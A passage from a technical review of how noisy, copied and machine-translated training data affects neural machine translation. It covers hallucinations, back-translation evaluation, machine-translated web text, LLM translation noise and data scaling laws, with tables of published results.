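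Copies may also explain most of the damage from the raw web crawl. If 4% of its pairs are copies, doubling the data with it adds nearly as many copies as the 5% experiment did. The losses are also almost the same. The 4% estimate is rough because it rests on only eight pairs out of 200, and some of those may have been English sentences, which do little harm. Exact copies are easy to filter out, but near-copies, such as a menu with half its items translated, are harder to find.

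### Fluent output that has nothing to do with the source

A hallucination, which is fluent output unrelated to the input, is harder for a user to notice than a German sentence in an English translation. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, give an example in which the German is about how rigorous inspections need to be, but the translation begins "blood alone moves the wheel of history". They call this a detached hallucination. An oscillatory hallucination is also unrelated to the source, but repeats the same few words.

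The researchers suspected that different patterns of wrong training pairs cause different kinds of hallucination. To test this, they trained small transformers on 160,000 German–English pairs from TED talks plus 21,000 wrong pairs, about 12% of the total. They arranged the wrong pairs in four ways. Each model then translated 21 German sentences of the same type as the wrong pairs, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

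| Wrong pairs in the training data | Translations of the 21 sentences | BLEU on the TED test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | 33.7 |
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different unrelated target | 7 detached | 33.8 |
| 21,000 different sources sharing 21 unrelated targets | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them word-for-word copies of a training target | 33.3 |
| 21 sources, each repeated with 1,000 unrelated targets | 16 oscillatory | 34.0 |
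| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | All 21 wrong targets reproduced exactly | 33.9 |

A system's errors can suggest which of these patterns is in its training data. If it keeps producing the same irrelevant sentence, the data probably contains that sentence many times with different sources. If its output oscillates, some source sentence may have too many targets. However, the experiment used only 21 test sentences, and the counts for the three middle patterns were lower in the English-to-German version, at 3, 2 and 10. Repeated sources still produced the most oscillation there.

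BLEU on the TED test set barely changed in any of these experiments, but on the 21 sentences, BLEU against correct translations fell from 20.6 to about 13 with the first two patterns and to below 1 with the last two. This weakens any claim that noise is harmless because the test score stayed stable.

A model can also hallucinate when its training pairs are correct but unusual. Raunak and colleagues estimated how much their model had memorised each training sentence by comparing how well models translated it with and without training on it. They then added common words, one at a time, to the start of the German sentences. At least one of these words caused a hallucination for 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences, compared with one of 100 others.

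They next looked at what happens when a model's output becomes training data. In sequence-level distillation, a model translates the source side of its training data, and a new, often smaller model learns from those translations. They counted likely hallucinations with a program that took the 1% of translations least similar in meaning to their sources, then flagged those that contained repetition or were identical to the translation of another sentence. The program flagged 41 of the original human translations and 120 translations from a model trained without added noise. A model trained on the shared wrong targets had 688 flagged. The other three models trained with noise had between 119 and 136, close to the count for the model trained without it.

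The numbers were much larger in back-translation. When the noisy English-to-German models translated a million English sentences, the program flagged 7,280 for the model with shared wrong targets and 5,009 for the one with unrelated pairs, but only 3 and 12 for the other two. The program could flag at most 10,000, so the true figure may be higher. About 176,000 of the million back-translations from the model with shared wrong targets were identical to the translation of another sentence.

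Raunak and colleagues did not train further models on this output, so its effect on translation quality can only be inferred. In distillation, the repeated sentences stay on the target side, and the new model should learn the same fault. In back-translation, they move to the source side, so the final model would see one German sentence paired with many unrelated English ones. That arrangement led to stuttering, but only on source sentences the model had trained on, which users are unlikely to type. The hallucinations are therefore probably more harmful in distillation, even though there are fewer of them.

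### Does back-translation only help with translated input?

The most awkward finding for back-translation, from Marie and colleagues, is that its BLEU gains come mostly from test sentences whose source is itself a translation. Users seldom need to translate text that was already translated from their target language. If back-translation helps only with such text, its success is largely an artefact of how WMT built its test sets.

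*On the evaluation of machine translation systems trained with back translation* tests this claim in four translation directions, with professional translators as judges. The table shows how adding back-translations to the parallel data changed the scores. Human scores are in standard deviations of each judge's ratings.

| Direction | Original source text: BLEU | Original: human score | Translated source text: BLEU | Translated: human score |
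|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | −1.4 | +0.13 | +7.6 | +0.11 |
| German to English | −1.7 | +0.10 | +5.7 | +0.07 |
| English to Russian | +0.6 | +0.31 | +10.1 | +0.10 |
| Russian to English | −2.6 | +0.25 | +8.5 | +0.09 |

On original text, BLEU fell in three of the four directions, but the translators preferred the back-translation model in all four. Their preference was slightly stronger on original text than on translated text, the opposite of what the criticism predicts. They saw the source sentence and rated whether the translation was correct and complete, so their preference was not based on fluency alone.

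The researchers also checked whether back-translation makes a model especially good at translating text that is itself a translation. They had translators turn English test sentences into German and back into English, so that each source sentence had an original and a translated version with the same reference. For English to German, using the translated version raised BLEU by 6.0 points for the model trained without back-translations and by 6.9 for the model trained with them. The other directions were similar. Translated text is easier for both models, and the difference between their improvements is far too small to account for gains of 6 to 10 points.

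The remaining possible cause is the German references, which are translationese when the source is original English. To measure how close each model's German came to that style, the researchers trained one language model on the output of each translation model. Translated German was about equally predictable to both language models, with perplexities of 36.8 with back-translation and 37.2 without. On text originally written in German, the perplexities were 57.4 and 82.2. Back-translation had therefore made the output more like natural German but no more like the references, and BLEU measures only similarity to the references. Native speakers who saw pairs of German translations without the source judged the back-translation model's more fluent in 50 of about 100 cases, and the other model's in 33.

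The study came from the Facebook group behind the best-known back-translation system, which had placed sixth on BLEU at WMT 2018 but first with human judges. Evidence from elsewhere points the same way. In the French-to-English experiments of Bogoychev and Sennrich, forward translation looked better on original French if one went by BLEU:

| Training data | Original French: average BLEU | Translated French: average BLEU |
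|---|---|---|
| Parallel data only | 37.3 | 35.2 |
| Plus back-translations | 36.0 | 39.5 |
| Plus forward translations | 38.0 | 33.6 |

Their human raters, however, preferred the fluency of back-translation on both translated and original French. The raters agreed rather poorly, especially about fluency, but the differences were statistically significant.

Bogoychev and Sennrich add that the two halves of a test set differ in subject as well as in translationese. French newspapers write about local elections in Quebec, while the English ones in these test sets write mostly about American and international affairs. Back-translation starts from English news, so it also trains the model on the subjects that English newspapers cover, and the translated French sentences cover the same subjects.

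To separate style from subject, they took English news that people had translated into French and had a machine translate it back. The result has English subjects but a translated style. A language model trained on original English news gave it a perplexity of 98.0, and one trained on machine translations of French news gave it 99.7. The first model's training data matches the text in subject and the second's matches it in style, so the close scores suggest that the two effects are about the same size.

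The quality of the model that generates the synthetic text matters for both methods, but more for forward translation. For Finnish to English, a back-translator 9 BLEU points better improved the final model by 1.1 points. A forward translator 6 points better improved it by 2.0, but the final model still only about matched the one trained without synthetic data. The pattern was the same for Estonian, with larger effects. This is what one would expect if the final model learns the translator's mistakes along with its vocabulary.

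The BLEU evidence against back-translation therefore fails, but the same experiments strengthen the case against machine-made text on the target side. Someone who collects training data from the web may have a lot of such text without knowing it.

### How much of the web is machine translation

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for sentences that appear on the web in several languages. They took a collection of matched sentence pairs and linked those that shared a sentence, so an English–Spanish pair and an English–Portuguese pair with the same English sentence became a set of three. This gave 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, and 57.1% of the sentences belonged to sets of three or more languages.

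That percentage covers only sentences for which the program had found a translation, and these are a minority in large languages (9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French ones). Thompson and colleagues inferred from translation quality, without direct observation, that machines had done the translating. A model that estimates translation quality without a reference gave sentences in sets of two an average score of 74.5, and sentences in sets of eight or more 68.3. Machine translation is the more likely explanation because few people would pay translators to produce bad versions of one sentence in eight languages.

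Small languages are affected most. In the ten languages with the least data, a sentence appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. When the researchers looked up a sample of the most widely translated sentences, most came from articles like "six tips for new boat owners", apparently written in English to attract advertising and then translated in bulk. Someone collecting text in a small language may therefore get weak translations of articles that were already poor in English.

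The tool that matched the sentences rates machine translations as closer to their sources than human ones, so the collection probably contains too many of them. But the web pages date from 2017 to 2020, before language models made translation cheaper and better, so the share of machine translations and their average quality are probably both higher now.

Training on such text measurably harms a model even when the translations are fairly good. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small language models on English that Google's Gemma 3 had translated from web pages in 24 languages, and compared them with models trained on the same amount of native English. Among models trained on a gigabyte of text, the native English model had a perplexity of 15.3 on ordinary English web pages, while the best model trained on translations, which were from Swedish,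 had 21.0.

Part of that gap again comes from subject matter, since the native model's training text came from the same web collection as the test text. The best translated corpora trailed by only about 1.3 to 1.6 points on news, textbooks and travel guides. A grammar test, where the model has to prefer a correct sentence to a faulty one, depends less on subject. The native model got 75.4% right and the best of the others got 74.4%, while most of the others scored between 70% and 74%. With a tenth of the data, three of the translated corpora did slightly better than native English, so the grammatical handicap appears only when a model has enough training text.

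Kunz also found that the better Gemma translated from a language, the better the resulting model predicted native text, with a correlation of about 0.8. The translated corpora were less varied than native English, with between 351,000 and 611,000 distinct words in 100 megabytes, compared with about 836,000.

Removing such text requires recognising it, which is getting harder. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) asked three 2025 models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to tell human from machine translations without seeing the source. For English, they recognised between 14% and 30% of the machine translations, because they labelled nearly everything as human. For Spanish, they recognised just under 60%, but giving them labelled examples lowered that to between 25% and 41%. Smaller classifiers trained for the task did well on the kinds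 of text and the translation systems they had trained on, and much worse on others. Passages of up to 300 tokens were easier to classify than single sentences. Bad translations were the easiest to spot, which helps because they are also the ones most worth removing.

### Notes, apologies and the wrong language

Language models also add comments to their translations, a kind of noise that older translation systems did not produce. In *TransClean*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) collected 792,000 translations from 12 open models in 22 language pairs, using a prompt that gave only the two languages and the source text. They then tried two more explicit prompts. The table shows how often a simple program found explanations or text in the wrong language for five of the models.

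| Model | Bare prompt | "Translate the following" | The same, plus "only output the target text" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.3% | 99.7% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 40.6% | 69.5% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 55.6% | 28.1% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3, 30 billion | 4.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| T5Gemma | 46.3% | 27.6% | 17.4% |

By a rough estimate, explanations made up about a third of the noise. The next most common kinds were alternative translations and replies that ignored the task, such as an offer to help. A clear instruction removes most of the noise. Nearly every model still had at least 3% noise with the strictest prompt, but some of that may be false alarms, because the program that detects noise searches for words like "explanation", which a correct translation can also contain.

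Detecting that an output contains extra text is easy, and the better methods did so more than 96% of the time. Recovering the translation is harder. The best method, another language model, returned exactly the right text in 54% of artificially noised cases and 52% of real ones. The test counts any difference in wording as a failure, so these figures understate how often the method recovered an acceptable translation. Noisy outputs can instead be discarded from training data, which removes little of the data if 3% of the translations are noisy but nearly all of it if 97% are.

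Qian and Scherrer were concerned with fair evaluation and did not train on the noisy output. In a forward-translated corpus, however, such text would be target noise, and much of it is regular enough for a model to learn. This can happen when a model trains on its own errors, as the Odia model did after lapsing into English.

### When noisy translations still help

In one large experiment, however, machine text on the target side improved most of the systems trained on it, even though some of the text was bad. De Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to translate English proceedings of the European Parliament into seven languages, producing over two million sentence pairs per language. In about 9,000 cases for Georgian and 4,000 for Ukrainian, instead of a translation, GPT-4o produced something like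 "You have been trained on data up until October 2023" in the target language. The researchers deleted every line in those two languages that contained "2023".

The data still contained a lot of noise. Native speakers rated samples of 100 sentences in five of the languages. They gave over 92% of the Macedonian and Ukrainian translations at least 80 points out of 100, but the single Georgian rater gave about 40% of the Georgian translations fewer than 40 points.

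De Gibert and colleagues then used the data to further train a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB and, for each language, the best available model from OPUS-MT, a collection of open translation systems. They report scores in ChrF, a simpler form of ChrF++.

| English into | OPUS-MT, before and after | NLLB, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish Gaelic | 41.6 → 52.1 | 49.9 → 51.8 |
| Georgian | 42.7 → 50.2 | 48.3 → 52.8 |
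| Somali | 44.2 → 46.4 | 45.9 → 46.1 |
| Icelandic | 52.0 → 53.8 | 48.0 → 52.9 |
| Basque | 55.0 → 55.7 | 52.1 → 56.3 |
| Ukrainian | 60.1 → 57.0 | 54.4 → 57.1 |
| Macedonian | 64.5 → 62.0 | 60.1 → 62.3 |

The data harmed only the OPUS-MT models for Ukrainian and Macedonian, where it was cleanest, while some of the noisiest data brought the largest gains. De Gibert and colleagues conclude that training tolerates more noise when a language has fewer resources. That may be true, but the languages with the noisiest translations also had the weakest OPUS-MT models, which had the most to gain from almost any data.

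After training, the two models scored within a point of each other in six of the seven languages, however far apart they had started. This suggests a simpler explanation, that training on the synthetic data pulls a model towards a certain score, raising models that start below it and lowering those that start above it. In Ukrainian, OPUS-MT started three points above that level and fell to it, while NLLB started nearly three points below and rose. Forward translation works here because GPT-4o translated better than most of the models trained on its output, and it fails where GPT-4o was little better.

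The level may not depend only on errors in the translations. All the text is parliamentary debate, while the test set consists of news, textbooks and travel guides. In a further experiment, when the researchers paired the synthetic Ukrainian with the Parliament's own Finnish text, the OPUS-MT model got 1.8 points worse at translating Ukrainian into Finnish, even though people had written the Finnish it was learning to produce. Mistakes in GPT-4o's Ukrainian would have added noise only to the source side, so the narrow subject matter was probably part of the problem.

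The test set, Flores-200, is public and may have been in GPT-4o's training data, which could inflate the scores of systems trained on its output. Even so, the gains for Georgian and Gaelic are hard to dismiss. A 60-million-parameter model trained from scratch on only the synthetic Georgian pairs scored 49.5, while NLLB, which is about 20 times as large, scored 48.3 without further training.

For Basque, Icelandic and Macedonian, de Gibert and colleagues also compared their synthetic data with HPLT, a large collection of sentence pairs from the web. Models trained from scratch on the web pairs scored higher than those trained on the synthetic pairs, by 0.7 points for Icelandic and 4.4 for Macedonian. Models trained on both scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than those trained on the web pairs alone.

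## Whether more data or a larger model can make up for the noise

Khayrallah and Koehn measured the damage from adding noise to a fixed amount of clean text, and most other studies also compare systems at a single data size. These comparisons cannot show how the effect of noise changes as the data grows. A gap of a few BLEU points might close with ten times as much text, and then it would make sense to collect everything without worrying much about errors. If the gap never closes, the money is better spent on cleaning.

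In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained the same models on growing amounts of text and tracked how the loss fell. They used up to 512 million sentence pairs at a time from Google's in-house collection of 2.2 billion English–German pairs. Training the models for 20 curves, each with ten data sizes, took about 25,000 hours on Google's TPU processors.

### A formula with two regimes

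The loss here is the average per token on a held-out test set. Bansal and colleagues found that it follows a simple formula, where D is the number of training pairs in millions:

L(D) = α(1/D + C)^p

The other three numbers come from fitting the curve to the measured losses. The scaling exponent p sets how fast the loss falls as the data grows, and α multiplies the whole curve. C reflects the limits of the model, so a larger model has a smaller C. As the data grows without limit, 1/D approaches zero and the loss approaches its minimum, αC^p.

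Their standard model had six encoder layers, six decoder layers and about 300 million parameters. On clean data, the fit gave α = 1.969, C = 0.057 and p = 0.285. The table shows the losses these values imply, and those of a hypothetical larger model with half the C.

| Training pairs | Loss, standard model | Loss, imaginary larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| 2 million | 1.67 | 1.64 |
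| 17.5 million | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| 256 million | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| 512 million | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Unlimited | 0.87 | 0.71 |

With little data, 1/D is much larger than C, and the loss is roughly αD^(−p). Each doubling of the data then multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.285), or about 0.82. Model size hardly matters in this data-limited regime. At one million pairs, the larger model is better by less than 0.02.

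With a lot of data, C dominates and the loss is roughly αC^p(1 + p/(CD)). Doubling the data still halves the gap between the loss and its floor, but that gap is already small. Going from 256 to 512 million pairs lowers the standard model's loss by less than 0.01, while the larger model's loss is 0.15 lower. In this capacity-limited regime, improving the model helps more than adding data.

The regimes meet where one more sentence pair is worth the same under both approximations. That value is αp/D^(1+p) under the first and αpC^(p−1)/D² under the second, so they are equal when D = 1/C, which is about 17.5 million pairs for the standard model. A system trained on 320,000 Turkish–English pairs is far below that point and needs more text, while one trained on a German web crawl is far above it and would benefit more from a larger model.

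The formula fit the clean data well. Only C had to change across five models with 170 to 800 million parameters, some with deep encoders and some with deep decoders. The researchers also left one model out of the fit and accurately predicted its losses from its size. The exponents are given to three decimals but are less certain than that. The loss varies by up to 2% from one training run to the next, and in a simulation this alone gave the exponent a standard deviation of 0.02, so a difference between 0.28 and 0.30 is not meaningful.

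### What filtering is worth

To test natural noise, Bansal and colleagues used English–German ParaCrawl, a later version of the web collection that had ruined Khayrallah and Koehn's network. They compared a set of about 750 million sentence pairs with two filtered versions of it. The first filter, Bicleaner, combines hand-written rules with a classifier that judges whether two sentences are translations of each other. It kept about 300 million pairs. The second, contrastive data selection, scores each pair with two related models, only one of which has had extra training on trusted text. It ranks pairs higher if the extra training makes them more probable, and here it kept the higher-scoring half.

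| Training data | α | C | p | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaCrawl, lightly cleaned | 2.501 | 0.034 | 0.278 | 0.98 |
| Contrastive data selection | 2.235 | 0.054 | 0.278 | 0.99 |
| Bicleaner | 2.130 | 0.064 | 0.278 | 0.99 |

Filtering lowered α, but a single exponent fitted all three curves, and they level off at nearly the same loss. Filtered text gives a lower loss at any given size, but the advantage shrinks as the data grows. At ten million pairs, the fitted loss is 1.43 without filtering and 1.29 with Bicleaner. Without filtering, it takes about 17 million pairs to reach 1.29.

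Filtering gains less than that exchange rate suggests, because the pairs it discards are poor but still useful. With little data, one pair kept by Bicleaner is as useful as (2.501/2.130)^(1/0.278), or about 1.8, unfiltered pairs, but Bicleaner keeps only one pair in 2.5. A pair kept by contrastive selection is as useful as 1.5 unfiltered ones, but the method keeps only one in two. Training on the whole crawl should therefore give slightly better results when there is enough computing time, and filtering is better when there is not. Bansal and colleagues add that a filter tends to favour text resembling its trusted examples, a bias that more unfiltered text would avoid.

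Bansal and colleagues had already removed duplicates, very long sentences and text in the wrong language from their "unfiltered" data, which may explain why their result differs from the loss of ten BLEU points that Khayrallah and Koehn saw after adding raw ParaCrawl. The language check should catch most untranslated sentences on the target side, which did far more harm in the earlier experiments than any other kind of noise.

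The loss is also a poor way to detect copying. If a model gives a 5% probability to starting a copy, the loss for the whole sentence rises by only 0.05, yet beam search can still output the copy. Bansal and colleagues found that BLEU follows the loss almost linearly, but they tested models trained on ordinary parallel data. Their result supports leaving in the noise that remains after a few quick checks, but it doesn't support skipping those checks.

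### Random errors raise the floor

To create artificial noise, the researchers corrupted either the source or the target side of clean sentence pairs. They replaced 10% of the characters with random ones, deleted 15% of the words, and paired 10% of the sentences incorrectly. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, the German target begins "Profus=on ist4eine Kühr/noe".

| Training data | α | C | p | Loss floor |
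|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs | 1.969 | 0.064 | 0.296 | 0.87 |
| Source noise | 2.222 | 0.067 | 0.296 | 1.00 |
| Target noise | 2.772 | 0.323 | 0.296 | 1.98 |

Again, one exponent fits all the curves. Well below the crossover, a fixed multiple of the data makes up for the noise, about 1.5 times as many pairs for source noise and 3.2 times as many for target noise. But unlike the curves for filtered and unfiltered web text, these level off at different losses. A standard model reaches a loss of 1.00 with about 27 million clean pairs, and no amount of source-noised text brings the loss below that. With noisy targets, the crossover comes at about three million pairs, and even unlimited data only matches the loss from one million clean pairs.

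So more data cannot always make up for random errors, at least for a model of this size, and errors on the target side do much more harm than errors on the source side.

The target-noise penalty probably overstates the harm to translations, though. If a tenth of all characters are random, a five-letter word survives intact 59% of the time. A model that has learned this noise perfectly will give the correct word a probability of at most 0.59, even when the source leaves no doubt about it. On clean text that adds 0.53 to the loss at that word, which is nearly half the distance between the two floors. The correct word may still be the most probable, in which case beam search will find it. This would fit Khayrallah and Koehn's finding that mismatched sentences in half the training pairs lowered their network's score by less than two BLEU points.

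Source noise harms the model more indirectly. Deleting English words from the source trains the model to add German words that match nothing in it, and more pairs of the same kind only reinforce this.

Bansal and colleagues leave open whether a larger model would bring the floors closer together. They varied model size only on clean data. In all their tests of noise, filtering and back-translation, the model trained on the data had six encoder and six decoder layers.

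### Back-translations scale worse

Random noise is independent of the sentence it falls on, so with enough data a model should in principle be able to learn what the clean text looked like. But a back-translator repeats its regular errors however many sentences it translates. Bansal and colleagues expected this difference to matter but did not know whether it would change the floor of the scaling law, the exponent or both.

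Four German-to-English models, with 2, 6, 32 and 64 encoder layers and six decoder layers each, translated the German side of the parallel collection. The standard model then trained on these translations. The German was the same as in the real pairs, so only the English differed.

| Source of the English | α | C | p | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translator with 2 encoder layers | 2.343 | 0.059 | just under 0.20 | 1.34 |
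| Back-translator with 6 | 2.288 | 0.054 | just under 0.20 | 1.29 |
| Back-translator with 32 | 2.251 | 0.040 | just under 0.20 | 1.19 |
| Back-translator with 64 | 2.224 | 0.037 | just under 0.20 | 1.16 |
| Parallel data | 1.196 | 0.048 | 0.271 | 0.53 |

The researchers report that the exponent dropped from about 0.28 to about 0.19. No other change they made to the data or the model had such an effect. The floors are also higher than for real pairs.

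How much higher is uncertain, because the 1.196 in the last row looks like a misprint. The same model has an α of 1.969 on clean pairs in the other two comparisons that include it. With that value, the floor for parallel data is 0.86, in line with the others, and about ten million real pairs are enough to reach 1.16, the best result possible with unlimited text from the largest back-translator. With the printed value, the floor is 0.53 and little more than one million pairs are enough. The conclusion is the same either way, but the lower floor would make back-translation look far worse than it probably is.

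Well below the crossover, the amount of back-translated data needed to match a given amount of real data grows as the real amount raised to the power 0.271/0.197, or about 1.4. This calculation doesn't use the doubtful number. Matching ten times as much real data therefore takes about 24 times as much back-translated data, whereas with random noise it would take only ten times as much.

A likely reason is that large collections are valuable for their rare words and constructions. A new real pair may contain a German term and its correct English equivalent for the first time. A back-translator that wasn't trained on the term will probably mistranslate it, and the final model then learns little or nothing correct from the pair. As a collection grows, more of the new material in it is missing from the back-translator's training data.

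A larger back-translator lowered α and C but did not restore the exponent. Its advantage grows with the amount of data. Training on the largest model's text gives a loss 0.13 lower than training on the smallest model's at one million pairs, and 0.18 lower at the floor. The choice of back-translator therefore matters more at hundreds of millions of sentences, which helps to explain why Sennrich and colleagues, with 3.6 million back-translated sentences, saw so little difference between a good back-translator and a mediocre one.

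These numbers may not reflect how well back-translation works in normal use, because the model trained on back-translations alone. Models usually train on real pairs too, which can correct some of the systematic errors, and the gains that Edunov and colleagues reported came from such mixtures.

The other reason is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising. Bansal and colleagues used the same dropout rate everywhere. When they picked the best rate for each amount of parallel data, the exponent for real pairs fell from 0.27 to 0.23. Some of the gap between real and back-translated data could therefore come from a dropout rate that suits one better than the other, though probably not all of it, given the difference in floors.

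### Larger models on clean and synthetic data

A year earlier, an overlapping group at Google had varied model size instead of the amount of data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021) trained 95 models on a fixed 2.2 billion sentence pairs, so that data would not be the limit. They varied the depth of the encoder, the decoder or both from 2 to 64 layers, and the largest model had more than three billion parameters.

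They found that the total number of parameters does not predict the loss, because it matters where the parameters are. Their formula treats the encoder and the decoder separately:

L = a · (N̄ₑ/Nₑ)^pₑ · (N̄_d/N_d)^p_d + L∞

Nₑ and N_d are the numbers of parameters in the encoder and the decoder, and N̄ₑ and N̄_d are those of a baseline with six layers in each. L∞ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model, and a is the most that enlarging the baseline can reduce its loss. The decoder's exponent was larger than the encoder's on every test set, so enlarging the decoder lowers the loss faster than enlarging the encoder. At equal loss, however, models with large encoders scored better on automatic measures of translation quality. Enlarging both together came very close to the best possible loss.

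How much a larger model helps depends on whether the source or the reference side of the test set is the original text. Ghorbani and colleagues estimated that, to leave no more than 0.05 of the removable loss, the baseline has to grow to 2.5 times its size when the source is original, and to 11 times when the reference is original German and the source is a translation. Natural text is harder to predict than translated text, so a large model has more to learn.

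On original source text, larger models kept lowering the loss, but beyond a certain size their scores fell on both BLEU and BLEURT, a trained metric. Without human ratings, this decline is weak evidence that large models stop getting better at the job users want done, because back-translation had also lowered BLEU on this kind of text while professional translators preferred its output. When Bansal and colleagues added data instead of parameters, they found no systematic difference between the two directions.

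None of these models trained on deliberately synthetic text. To test such text, Ghorbani and colleagues collected German web documents, filtered out machine output, and back-translated the rest with a 380-million-parameter model, which again produced about 2.2 billion pairs. They then trained models of increasing size on this data alone. Test loss improved up to about 400 million parameters. Beyond that, larger models kept fitting the training data better but got worse on every test set.

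This is the most direct evidence on whether a larger model can make up for noise in back-translations, and for this data it could not. One possible explanation is that the synthetic English comes from a single model and has that model's patterns, such as one English phrase used for three different German ones. A small final model can learn only the broad correspondence between the two languages, but a large one can also learn these patterns. Learning them lowers the loss on more text from the same back-translator but does not help with English that people write.

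Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that the turning point reflects the size of the back-translator, since the two are so close, at 400 million and 380 million parameters. If so, synthetic data for a large model has to come from a model at least as large. They used only one back-translator, so the match could be a coincidence, and they left it to others to test the explanation. The later experiments do not test it, because although Bansal and colleagues used four back-translators, their final model, at about 300 million parameters, was smaller than the turning point. Training several sizes of final model on text from each of several back-translators would test it.

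Results were even less encouraging with forward translations. Trained on 2.2 billion English sentences paired with machine-translated German, even the smallest models reached a loss of about 0.16 and showed signs of overfitting. Machine-translated German is so regular that larger models have almost nothing more to learn from it. Ghorbani and colleagues warned that as machine translation spreads on the web, models trained on web text might run into the same problem.

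Large models may be able to use back-translated text when it is mixed with real pairs. Liu, Duh and colleagues (2020), in *Very Deep Transformers for Neural Machine Translation*, found a way to initialise transformers that keeps training stable with up to 60 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers. These models beat six-layer ones by as much as 2.5 BLEU. On the 2014 English–French test set, their best result was 43.8 BLEU without back-translation and 46.4 with it. A very deep model can therefore gain from back-translated text, which rules out reading the Google result to mean that large models cannot use it. The scores don't show whether depth helps a model cope with the errors, since a shallow model might gain just as much from the same text.

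### Synthetic data in recent systems

The largest systems now routinely mix real and synthetic text, and their builders have to choose how much of each to use. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that succeeds NLLB and covers more than 1,600 languages. Many of these have no parallel text except the Bible, and some have none at all. The team translated web pages and PDF documents in about 2,000 languages with two systems, NLLB and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with extra training on translation. Filtering reduced roughly 400 million sentences to 230 million, though the paper elsewhere gives the volume as 135 million and 270 million.

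To choose the filter, Alastruey and colleagues compared each sentence with its translation for similarity in meaning, using a model that represents sentences from all these languages in a common form. They set lenient, medium and strict thresholds based on the average similarity of matching Bible verses, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each filtered version of the data. The scores are in ChrF++, for translation from English.

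| Training data | Into high-resource languages | Into low-resource | Into very low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| No back-translations | 44.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 |
| Lenient filter | 46.1 | 20.3 | 23.6 |
| Medium filter | 46.3 | 20.8 | 24.3 |
| Strict filter | 46.9 | 20.7 | 24.1 |

Including translation into English, the back-translations added between 1.1 and 4.4 points, while the choice of threshold never changed the score by more than 0.8. This is roughly what one would expect from the ParaCrawl experiments. The strict filter was best only for the high-resource languages, which can most easily do without the discarded text.

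The team also tried different proportions of synthetic and real tokens. They fixed the number of tokens in each training batch, so every synthetic token replaced a real one.

| Synthetic share of the tokens | Into high-resource | Into low-resource | Into very low-resource | Very low-resource into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 38.2 |
| 5% | 46.5 | 18.4 | 21.1 | 39.7 |
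| 10% | 46.7 | 18.8 | 21.3 | 40.1 |
| 20% | 46.9 | 19.3 | 21.1 | 41.1 |
| 50% | 47.4 | 20.1 | 20.7 | 40.8 |
| 75% | 47.7 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 39.9 |

For most languages, using more synthetic text improved translation, even when it replaced three quarters of the real text. Real pairs are otherwise more valuable, but these were a poor match for the test sentences, which are modern prose. The largest sources of parallel data were a collection of dictionaries and the Bible, whose language is often old and formal. Back-translated web pages contain errors, but their subject matter is closer to that of the test sentences.

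For the languages with the least data, Alastruey and colleagues recommend a synthetic share of only 10% to 20%. There is good evidence that scores peak in this range for translation into English, where the score falls by 1.2 points between 20% and 75%. For translation out of English, the scores for shares from 5% to 75% differ by no more than 0.6 points and vary without a pattern. A limit for these languages would make sense, because the systems that wrote the synthetic text are weakest in them.

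These tests all used one size of model, and the team leaves the relation between the amount of synthetic data and translation quality to later work. Their finished systems, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, matched or beat a general-purpose language model with 70 billion, which shows that size is a poor substitute for suitable data. Such general models can often interpret text in a rare language but frequently fail to produce it.

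For a language pair with plenty of real text, the benefit of synthetic data is smaller and depends on when in training it is used. In *DIETA*, Kasela, Braga and colleagues (2025) trained five versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter model to translate between Italian and English. They had about 208 million real pairs, after using a language model to filter out pairs it classified as non-translations, and 352 million back-translations, 144 million from news and the rest from the web. The averages below are over their five test sets.

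| Training | BLEU into Italian | BLEU into English |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs, one pass | 41.0 | 43.7 |
| Real pairs and news back-translations, one pass | 38.9 | 43.2 |
| Real pairs, two passes | 41.2 | 43.9 |
| Real pairs, then real pairs and news back-translations | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| The same, then a third pass with web back-translations added | 41.4 | 45.8 |

In the tables Kasela and colleagues report, the model trained with synthetic data from the start did worse than the one trained on real pairs alone in nine of ten comparisons, although their discussion attributes gains of one to three points on four of the test sets to synthetic data. When they instead added the news back-translations after a first pass through the real pairs, scores were 1.7 points higher into English and 0.4 higher into Italian than after a second pass through real pairs only.

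It is unclear why the order matters. The training format marked the languages but not which pairs were synthetic, and the back-translations came from greedy search, which had added only about a point in Edunov and colleagues' experiments. A model that has already learned from real pairs may be less easily misled by such text. However, the versions with a second pass had more training in total, so only the comparison between the two-pass versions is fair.

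The third pass more than doubled the amount of synthetic text but changed the averages by 0.2 points or less. Poor quality in the new text is unlikely to be the reason, since a much larger model, with about 10 billion parameters, had translated it. More likely, the model being trained was already too small for its data. Bansal and colleagues fitted a C of 0.11 for a model of the same decoder-only type with about 300 million parameters, which puts its crossover at about nine million pairs. Even for a somewhat larger model and another language, 208 million real pairs are far beyond that point. Doubling the parameters would probably have improved the averages more than the extra 208 million back-translations did.

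## Training on corrupted input, and whether it carries over to other errors

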